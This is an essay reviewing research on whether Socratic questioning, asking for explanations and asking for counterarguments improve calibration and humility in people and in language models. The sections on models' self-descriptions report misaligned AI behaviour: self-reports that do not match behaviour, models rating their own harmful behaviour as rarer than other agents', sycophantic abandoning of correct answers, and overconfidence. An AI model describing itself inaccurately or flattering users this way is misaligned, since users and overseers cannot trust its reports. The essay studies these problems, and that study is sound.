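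Therapists use Socratic questioning to help depressed patients examine beliefs such as "I ruin everything". Braun and colleagues (2015) rated how much therapists used it in the early sessions of cognitive therapy with 55 depressed adults. Patients' symptoms improved more after sessions in which their therapist had used it more than usual, even after accounting for the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist. Vittorio and colleagues (2022) later found evidence that changes in patients' thinking helped explain the link. Neither study randomly assigned how much questioning therapists used, so patients who were about to improve may have been easier to question. The studies also measured relief from depression, not calibration. Depressed people's beliefs about themselves are often too harsh, so successful questioning may make them doubt one particular belief but leave them more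 confident in their abilities.

### Why feeling safe matters

People may treat a challenge to their beliefs as a threat to their self-esteem. According to Hanel and colleagues, they can protect themselves by dismissing the challenge, which looks arrogant, or by quickly agreeing to end it, which looks servile. Thinking about a cherished value is supposed to make them secure enough to consider that they might be wrong. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the exercise works than that this explanation is correct. Hanel and colleagues did not measure how threatened people felt by the debate, and those who had written about their values reported feeling more scared and vulnerable before it, as well as more empathic.

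Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to promote humility can backfire when they threaten someone's core beliefs. They designed a four-module online course for people in religious or spiritual conflicts. The course starts by affirming participants' values and introduces humility only in the second module. Participants also describe their conflict in the third person, because earlier research found that this distance makes people humbler. Lee and colleagues have not yet reported whether the course works.

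Doubt can unsettle people even when no one is arguing with them. In PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health*, the researcher Prinzing explains that people rely on fairly fixed ideas to make sense of their lives, so humility that destabilises those ideas could harm their well-being.

Mahjabin and Baten tried to make the conversation feel safe by instructing the chatbot to be friendly and accepting. They suggest that people also have less reason to fear embarrassment with a chatbot than with another person, but they did not test a human questioner for comparison. A warmer questioner may get more admissions of error, but reassurance alone gives people no information about which of their beliefs are false.

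### When language models describe themselves

A language model could have the same conversation and fill in the same questionnaire, but its score would be useful only if models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour. Several teams have tested this since 2025.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In the honesty task, a model answered factual questions, some about invented things, and stated its confidence twice, so the researchers could check its calibration and consistency. Post-training had made the models' self-descriptions more stable but not more informative about their behaviour. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant.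 Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy barely changed. Mahjabin and Baten's experiment measured only questionnaire scores, so it cannot rule out that people's humility scores rose with little change in their behaviour.

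The Big Five may be too broad for a fair test, since even in people they seldom correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the task they were about to do. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers varied the instructions and sampling settings for each model, then checked whether its answers and its behaviour changed together.

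| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Handling confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the questionnaire could influence the behaviour. Models that had just answered questions about a policy, such as holding to their own view, tended to adopt it. For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared when the task was in a new conversation. The negative figures for stereotypes mean that models produced more stereotyped associations when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

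The confidence result is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a model's calibration by asking about its attitudes. But much of the link that remained when the conversation changed came from a few models. Across all the tasks together, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link, and Kocielnik and colleagues call the confidence finding provisional. The difference between the two columns also matters for any attempt to repeat Mahjabin and Baten's experiment on a model. If the model filled in the humility scale straight after the Socratic conversation, it would be generating its answers from text that still included the lesson. A fair test would put the questionnaire and the factual questions in separate conversations.

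*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether questionnaires written for people ask models about the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as hedging and refusing harmless requests, and each model answered every item 30 times. Contreras then compared these self-descriptions with 151 people's ratings of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The average correlation was 0.09. For caution it was −0.14, even though the raters judged caution more reliably than any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

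The answers were highly consistent across items, as they were in Mahjabin and Baten's human sample, so consistency does not guarantee that a questionnaire predicts behaviour. Using another language model as the judge may not solve the problem. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who asked one model to grade another's humility might find that the grades matched the model's self-description when human readers' ratings would not.

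Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' self-descriptions are specific to the model giving them. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions correlated with actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the models saw the same questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

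When the behaviour was harmful, the models also estimated its frequency as 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This bias resembles human defensiveness, and asking about other agents reduces it, much as writing in the third person seems to help people. But a model could show the bias without feeling threatened. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to describe themselves consistently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. That description usually includes competence. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and capable.

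If a model instead said that its beliefs may well be wrong, that would mostly reflect what its training and the conversation had made it likely to say. The answer would be evidence about calibration only if models that gave humbler answers also had more accurate confidence, or if a model's confidence became more accurate after the Socratic conversation. None of these experiments gave a model the humility scale and checked for either result.

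A model that describes its habits badly might still recognize when a particular answer is doubtful. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation producing a response can contain information about that response, but that no single computation contains a tendency spanning many situations. "I am often wrong" and "I am 60 percent sure of this answer" therefore need separate tests, and the second is much easier to check against the facts.

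## Asking for an explanation: people find gaps, models produce text

Many people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking for an explanation is a mild form of Socratic questioning, because the questioner doesn't have to find a contradiction or even know the subject. It is also easy to ask this of a language model, which will produce an explanation for almost anything.

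### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. People learned to use a 7-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after explaining than before.

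The drop is usually modest. When Meyers, Gretton and colleagues asked 240 people to explain one of six devices (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023), the average rating for that device fell from 3.99 to 3.60.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone asked for the capital of Mongolia finds out at once whether they can name it, but people can use a zipper for years without having to explain what the slider does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, partly because "How does this work?" can refer to either.

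On the usual account, people asked for an explanation try to produce one, get stuck, and treat this as evidence about what they know. Because the evidence comes from their own attempt, it should be specific to the topic. Someone who gets stuck explaining zippers learns little about how well they understand snow. If so, asking for explanations would lower people's confidence mainly where it was too high.

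Meyers and colleagues tested this by having people rate all six items again, including the five they had not explained. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table gives the average drop in rated understanding.

| Experiment | Item explained | Items not explained | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
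| 2: devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural events and economic issues | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain one thing, people also rated their knowledge of unrelated things lower. Copying out a text lowered the ratings a little too, so part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice. Much of the effect therefore looks like a general loss of confidence, which does not help people tell what they understand from what they don't.

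One detail suggests that the attempt itself still matters. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that item higher afterwards, but rated their understanding of everything else lower. Perhaps these explanations went better than people had expected. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, concludes that a failed explanation temporarily makes people recognise gaps in their knowledge of that item and feel less knowledgeable about most other items.

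### Explaining a policy and defending it

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure to politics. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After people explained how two of the policies worked, their average rating for those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45. The 87 people who had stated their positions beforehand also became slightly more moderate. The average strength of their positions fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against).

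In a second experiment, some people listed reasons for their position instead of explaining the policy, and their positions did not change. Fernbach and colleagues argue that reasons can draw on values or hearsay, so people can give them without knowing much about the policy. An explanation of how a flat tax would work is harder to improvise.

The effect on political positions has not held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and a third experiment, on donations to advocacy groups, with 343. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate. FORRT's public record of replications lists another failure, by Walker and colleagues (2023), in which positions were more extreme when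 people set out their understanding of a policy.

The evidence for the drop in rated understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence for the change in attitudes. People can admit that they understand a policy less well than they thought and still support it just as strongly. Admitting this is only part of intellectual humility, which also includes a willingness to revise one's beliefs.

Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. "Why do you support a flat tax?" and "How would a flat tax work?" both sound Socratic, but the first invites a defence. Asking someone for reasons against their own view is a third kind of request.

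Confronting people with what they don't know may also raise their humility scores slightly. In *Can reasoning make you humble?*, Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues (2025) gave 828 Italians short knowledge tests on topics such as climate change and anxiety medication. Their average score on the six-item humility scale, here running from 0 to 100, rose from 71.1 two weeks before the tests to 72.2 just after them, an increase of about 0.07 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group, so the tests may not have caused the increase.

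### Whether a model can get stuck

To find a gap in the same way, a language model would have to fail at the explanation and become less confident as a result. A person who doesn't know the next step may stop writing, but a model can always produce another token. It may write "I'm not sure how this part works", but only if its training has made those words likely at that point.

A person asked to explain why a wrong diagnosis is correct might notice how hard it is, but older models could explain wrong answers as readily as right ones. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 exam questions paired with randomly chosen wrong answers and told it to explain each answer. They then gave the same model these explanations as worked examples for new questions. On one set of medical questions, the model got 59.4 percent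 right with explanations of wrong answers and 59.6 percent with explanations of right ones.

Asking models to rate their own explanations also revealed little. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) had InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve problems step by step and give a confidence for each step. The ratings were mostly very high on all five sets of questions. In one reply, to a question about how many peaches Steven has, the model gave 100 percent for each of its three steps and for the answer. The researchers learned more by rewording a question, or sampling several replies to it, and checking whether the explanations agreed. Agreement tended to be higher when the model's answer was right.

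*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model explains its own answer by generating more text, without consulting a record of how it arrived at the answer. Whether newer models can inspect their own workings is a separate question from the illusion of explanatory depth, because someone explaining a zipper is thinking about zippers, not about their own brain. A model could likewise find a gap by checking the explanation it has just written.

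But a visible flaw in the explanation does not always lower the model's confidence. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model called all four options symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, which left no possible answer. It then chose bradycardia, the correct answer, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it had answered without reasoning.

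This single example does not test the illusion. No published experiment seems to have put a language model through Rozenblit and Keil's procedure of rating its understanding, writing an explanation, and rating its understanding again. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) comes closest. A model writes an explanation of a topic, generates questions and answers from it, and then has to answer the questions. A model that writes a good explanation but fails the questions has a gap in its understanding. The method doesn't measure whether the model's confidence falls as a result. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tests for the illusion in people, comparing university students who got explanations from ChatGPT with students who did not.

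A direct test on models would need a comparison like the copied bedroom description, since a model might change its rating just because someone asked twice. The test would also need questions with known answers, to show whether the ratings fell most where the model was wrong.

### How an explanation can raise confidence

In some experiments, models became more confident when they explained before answering, probably because they then predicted the answer from text that included the explanation. Without an explanation, the token probability of answer a to question x is P(a | x). After the model has written an explanation r, it is P(a | x, r). If r ends with "so the answer must be B", B is almost the only plausible continuation. The probability then mainly measures how well B fits the explanation, which may be wrong.

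Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, reasoning in writing each time. Six explanations lead to A and four lead to B. At the end of each one, the model assigns a probability of 98 percent to the answer it has argued for. The average probability of A over the ten runs is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 60 percent. But the token probability in any single run is 98 percent for whichever answer it reached, because the uncertainty now lies in which explanation the model writes.

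Fu and colleagues measured the effect in seven models, all now several generations old, on more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Each model answered each question once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen answer in every model, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The table gives the calibration error, and its last two columns cover only questions on which the model chose the same answer both times.

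| Model | Direct | After reasoning | Direct, same answer | After reasoning, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

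Across the full set of questions, the two GPT models were better calibrated after reasoning, and reasoning also changed some of their answers. When the answer stayed the same, confidence rose while accuracy could not change, so calibration got worse in all seven models.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports a similar problem in newer models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer is 2 inches and the model says 3. As its reasoning converges on 3, the model gives that answer a higher probability than it did without reasoning. Across several sets of questions, written reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The problem was larger in a model trained to reason than in its ordinary counterpart. The length of the reasoning does not explain the problem, because longer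 reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

Agreement over ten samples remained reliable and often improved, as the example with A and B would suggest. Welch and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", with mixed results.

Explaining doesn't always make people less confident. Fu and colleagues cite research in which explaining an answer made people more confident in it, and Crawford and Ruscio found the same for justifying a belief. Asking a model to reason step by step towards an answer may be more like asking a person to defend a view than asking them to explain how a zipper works. The difference between people and models may therefore depend partly on the kind of explanation requested, and existing experiments don't separate the effect of the request from the effect of who or what is answering.

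### When written reasoning checks the answer

Written reasoning can also uncover mistakes. A model may try a second method, get a different result and go back to find the error. The explanation then contains evidence against the first answer, and the model's stated confidence can reflect that evidence.

Models trained to reason at length before answering show the clearest signs of better-calibrated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested five of these reasoning models and six ordinary chat models on six sets of questions. On average, the 11 models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions from law school admission tests but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

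Psychologists have long observed this hard-easy effect in people. It can arise whenever confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 50 percent on hard questions and 90 percent on easy ones, but confidence is 65 percent and 80 percent, then confidence is 15 points too high on the hard questions and 10 points too low on the easy ones. Finding the same pattern in people and models is therefore weak evidence that they judge their answers in the same way.

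Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent.

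| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is within range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row would be 0 if confidence fell as much as the chance of success did, and about 1 if confidence did not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an old chat model, scored 0.996. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the reasoning models' advantage was mainly that their confidence better matched their accuracy.

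This difference is impressive, but reasoning may not be the only cause. The chat models were also told to reason step by step on LifeEval, and the two groups differ in size, age and training. Their results also overlap. Overconfidence rose less with difficulty in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues classed as a chat model (0.19), than in Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model (0.33). Some models may also have seen the life tables in training. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and there seems to be no comparable test of models released in 2026.

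*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence that the reasoning itself can help. It compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration also improved as they reasoned, while the other models' did not. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to behaviors such as backtracking and exploring alternative approaches. The non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt guided them to reason in this way, which differences in training cannot explain.

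## Could you be wrong?: asking for reasons against an answer

A reasoning model that backtracks or tries an alternative is looking for ways its first answer might be wrong. Psychologists have asked people to do this since the 1970s. The request is more specific than asking for an explanation, because it tells people to look for reasons against their answer. It also differs from the elenchus, because the answerer rather than the questioner has to find the objection.

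### Writing down one reason against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered the first ten questions in the ordinary way and gave each answer a probability between 50 and 100 percent. For the next ten, before choosing an answer and giving a probability, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each alternative, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7.

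| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

On the ordinary questions, people would have got a better Brier score (0.233) by giving every answer the same confidence of 62.9 percent. After listing reasons, they did better than the equivalent constant confidence, which would have scored 0.221. Nearly half of the improvement came from better calibration and about a third from getting more answers right. The rest came from resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels and is therefore related to discrimination. Only the change in calibration was statistically significant.

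A second experiment tested which kind of reason mattered. Another 200 volunteers chose an answer first, then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The calibration index in the table is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, so 0 means perfect calibration.

| Reason written | Overconfidence, without and with the reason | Calibration index, without and with the reason |
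|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Against the chosen answer | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing an objection significantly improved calibration, though average confidence fell by less than one point. Koriat and colleagues were surprised that writing one of each had no significant effect. But the calibration index fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote only an objection, so the experiment is weak evidence that adding a supporting reason removes the benefit.

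People also found objections hard to produce. Of the 66 who had to write an objection to each answer, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis.

### Where people search their memory

Koriat and colleagues explain these results by dividing the task into two stages. People first search their memory until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence and decide how confident to be. In both stages, they favour reasons for an answer over reasons against it. In the first experiment, the average person listed 18.3 reasons for the alternatives and 13.4 against them. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and zero with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Asking people for objections redirects their search towards things they know but would not otherwise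 have considered.

Research on other biases supports this account. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One of their two experiments looked at how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. People who want to be fair may still not know what they have overlooked. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, propose that considering any plausible alternative outcome, not only the opposite, leads people to imagine several, which makes their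 judgement less biased.

But the correlations in the first experiment also suggest a cruder process, because strong objections lowered confidence no more than weak ones did. Koriat and colleagues conclude that having to write objections made people less confident in general, but that they still ranked their answers by the evidence in favour. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) likewise lists increased uncertainty as one way considering the opposite might work. The benefit would then resemble subtracting a few points of confidence from every answer.

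The order of the task may partly explain the missing correlation. People listed their reasons before choosing, so a strong case for one alternative would often have led them to choose it. The remaining objections would mostly have been ones they had already judged too weak to matter. The most useful effect of an objection may therefore be to change the answer, which does not appear as lower confidence.

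### Averaging a first and a second estimate

If the question brings different knowledge to mind, the second estimate should err differently from the first, and averaging the two should cancel some of the error. Suppose an event took place in 1800 and someone first guesses 1820. After thinking about why that might be wrong, they guess 1770. The second guess is worse, but the average is 1795, five years off. When the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, the average is closer than the first guess as long as the second is less than three times as far off.

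Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Then 50 of them saw their first estimates again and had to assume that these were wrong. They thought of reasons why, decided whether each date was too early or too late, and gave a new one. The other 51 simply estimated again. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 percent in the first group and by 0.3 percent in the second. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of another randomly chosen student reduced the error by 7.1 percent.

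The comparison between the two groups of students is less secure than it looks. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students who simply estimated again repeated their first date 20 percent of the time, while students who had considered why they might be wrong almost never did. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across events. A repeated date counts as zero improvement, and the median was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply estimated again.

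White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. Averaging reduced the error by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126, so the special instructions gave no extra benefit.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage of the instructions depends on the measure. They defend their measure by arguing that people's reluctance to change their minds is part of what the instructions are meant to overcome. Both teams agree that averaging two estimates from one person helps, but it is still doubtful whether people first need to ask themselves why they might be wrong. Sampling several answers from a language model is similar, and Matta and colleagues got their best-calibrated confidence figures this way, without any follow-up question.

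### Listing what one does not know

An objection is evidence that someone already has, but people can also ask themselves what evidence is missing. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) compared these two approaches among 254 people who answered eight questions with four options each. For example, they might have to choose which of four cars has the largest engine. Some participants wrote two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right. Others wrote two things they did not know, such as whether one of the cars was a sedan or an SUV.

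| Request | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Two reasons for another option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two requests reduced overconfidence by similar amounts but in different ways. People who argued for another option were no less confident, but they got more answers right, perhaps because some of them switched answers. People who listed unknowns became less confident, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who received no request.

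A further experiment tested whether listing unknowns lowers confidence only where it is too high. In the experiment, 250 people answered questions drawn at random from nine topics, first without being asked to list unknowns and then after being asked. On the four topics where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, people were already slightly underconfident on average. Their confidence went from 2.6 points too low to 3.9 points too low, a change small enough to be chance.

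This is better than lowering confidence by the same amount on every topic, but the difference between the two sets of topics fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The analysis also compared whole topics, so it does not show whether people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones within a topic.

Another of the experiments gives some reason to doubt that they did. Walters and colleagues asked 134 students to list reasons for their confidence on three questions and to rate each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). When a student's reasons were one point closer to "unknown", the student was 3.7 points less confident in that answer, but the answer was 3.3 points more likely to be right. The researchers had not predicted this, and the result rests on only three questions. If the pattern is real, students who focused on what they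 didn't know were less confident in some of the answers they were more likely to have right.

People can list only the gaps in their knowledge that they recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she knows that such weapons need enriched uranium, asking her to list unknowns may remind her that she doesn't know whether Iraq has any. An analyst who has never heard of enriched uranium can't list that gap, however carefully she thinks, so the request may work worst for people who know the least about the subject.

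### An imaginary organ and a famous effect

Language models seem well placed to benefit from such questions, because their training text contains objections to most well-known claims. Hills (2025) argues in *Could you be wrong* that models leave these objections out of ordinary answers because they tend to give the popular account of a subject. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT-4o, a model now several generations old, "Could you be wrong?" He found comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

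One of Hills's examples concerns the Glianorex, an organ that Griot and colleagues invented to test whether models recognise the limits of their medical knowledge. The question described four people and asked which best fitted a high risk of "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". The options also included "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". ChatGPT chose a man who worked in health care in a city and had a family history of the disorder and a variant of an enzyme that was also made up. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it said that it could, first because the disorder seemed to be hypothetical or fictional, as standard clinical references do not include it. Hills then made up his own disease, "Clapzym Morphistic Disorder", in case the Glianorex was in the training data. ChatGPT identified that one as fictional too.

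Griot and colleagues had found that even the best model, GPT-4o, recognised the limits of its knowledge on only 3.7 percent of such questions, and they concluded that models lack metacognition. Hills's exchange suggests another explanation. The model may have been able to tell that the disorder was unfamiliar but, as a medical student might, treated the question as an exam puzzle in which it had to pick the best option. If so, the follow-up question changed how the model interpreted the task, and may not have changed its estimate of which option fitted best.

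In the second example, Hills asked ChatGPT to describe the "too much choice effect", the idea that people choose less readily, or are less happy with their choice, when they have more options. ChatGPT explained the effect and described a well-known study in which shoppers could taste either 6 or 24 flavours of jam, and far more bought from the smaller selection. It mentioned that more choice can sometimes be good, but not that other researchers had struggled to reproduce the effect. A meta-analysis of 50 experiments had put the average effect at "virtually zero". When asked "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT brought up failed replications, publication bias and critical meta-analyses, but still concluded that the effect was real under certain conditions.

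The examples show that a short question can bring out relevant counterevidence the first answer left out. A student who read only the first answer would have missed the main scientific dispute about the effect. The process also resembles the redirected memory search in people. Textbook descriptions of a famous effect usually begin with the famous study, so a model trained to continue text is likely to begin there too. Asking whether the answer could be wrong makes criticism a more likely continuation.

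Hills ran each case more than ten times and always got similar replies. But he chose cases in which he knew the first answer had a flaw. In the third case, ChatGPT had assigned words such as "home" to Sara and "office" to John, and it acknowledged the gender stereotype when he asked. He does not report how often the models said "yes" when their first answer had been right, and he did not measure their confidence before and after the question.

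He also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. When he did this with a moral dilemma, ChatGPT eventually named omission bias, the preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Other researchers had already found this bias in models' answers to such dilemmas. But ChatGPT also named many other biases. A long enough list will probably include the real flaw, and a user who doesn't already know which one it is may be no better off.

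### How much a "yes" tells the user

The literal answer to "Could you be wrong?" is "yes" for almost any claim. If a model always says "yes", its reply is truthful but gives the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If it says "yes" to the follow-up equally often after right and wrong answers, 70 percent of the answers followed by a "yes" are right, the same share as before anyone asked. If it says "yes" after 95 percent of its wrong answers and 60 percent of its right ones, there are 285 admissions after wrong answers and 420 after right ones. The chance that an answer followed by "yes" is right is then 420 / 705, or about 60 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

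odds of being right after "yes" = (700 / 300) × (0.60 / 0.95) ≈ 1.47

The reply contributes only the second fraction, which equals 1 whenever the model admits possible error equally often after right and wrong answers, however often that is.

| "Yes" after wrong answers | "Yes" after right answers | Right, if the model said "yes" | Right, if it said "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
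| 95% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 37% | 90% |

The model in the middle row answers "no" less often than "yes", but its "no" is more useful. It is right in 280 of the 295 cases where it answers "no", so a user could accept those answers and check the rest. The model in the bottom row says it could be wrong least often, but those replies are the most informative.

When a model says "yes, I could be wrong," its reasons can be informative even if the "yes" is not. ChatGPT's reply about the Glianorex said that the disease was absent from the standard medical references, an objection that applies to very few answers. The reply also listed missing context and the complexity of the disorder's causes, which a model could say about almost any diagnosis. Researchers could test whether specific objections follow wrong answers more often than right ones by having people rate how specific the objections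 are without knowing which answers were correct. There might be no difference, because GPT-3.5 could explain wrong exam answers as usefully as right ones, so a model may also be able to write a specific and plausible objection to a correct answer.

The question "Could you be wrong?" may seem to hint at a mistake without giving any evidence of one. Asking the model for the strongest evidence against its answer, and then for a new probability, would be less likely to seem like a hint. It would also give researchers a number they could check.

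### Asking debaters to imagine losing

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate public policy in pairs. Each of the 60 debates had three rounds, and after writing each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two figures should add up to 100 regardless of who argues better. If they add up to more, an observer can tell that at least one side is overconfident without knowing which, just as contradictory beliefs in the elenchus reveal an error without showing which belief is false.

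The models' average confidence in winning rose from 72.9 percent after the opening speeches to 83.3 percent after the closing ones. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides ended up more than 75 percent sure of winning. People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite research in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

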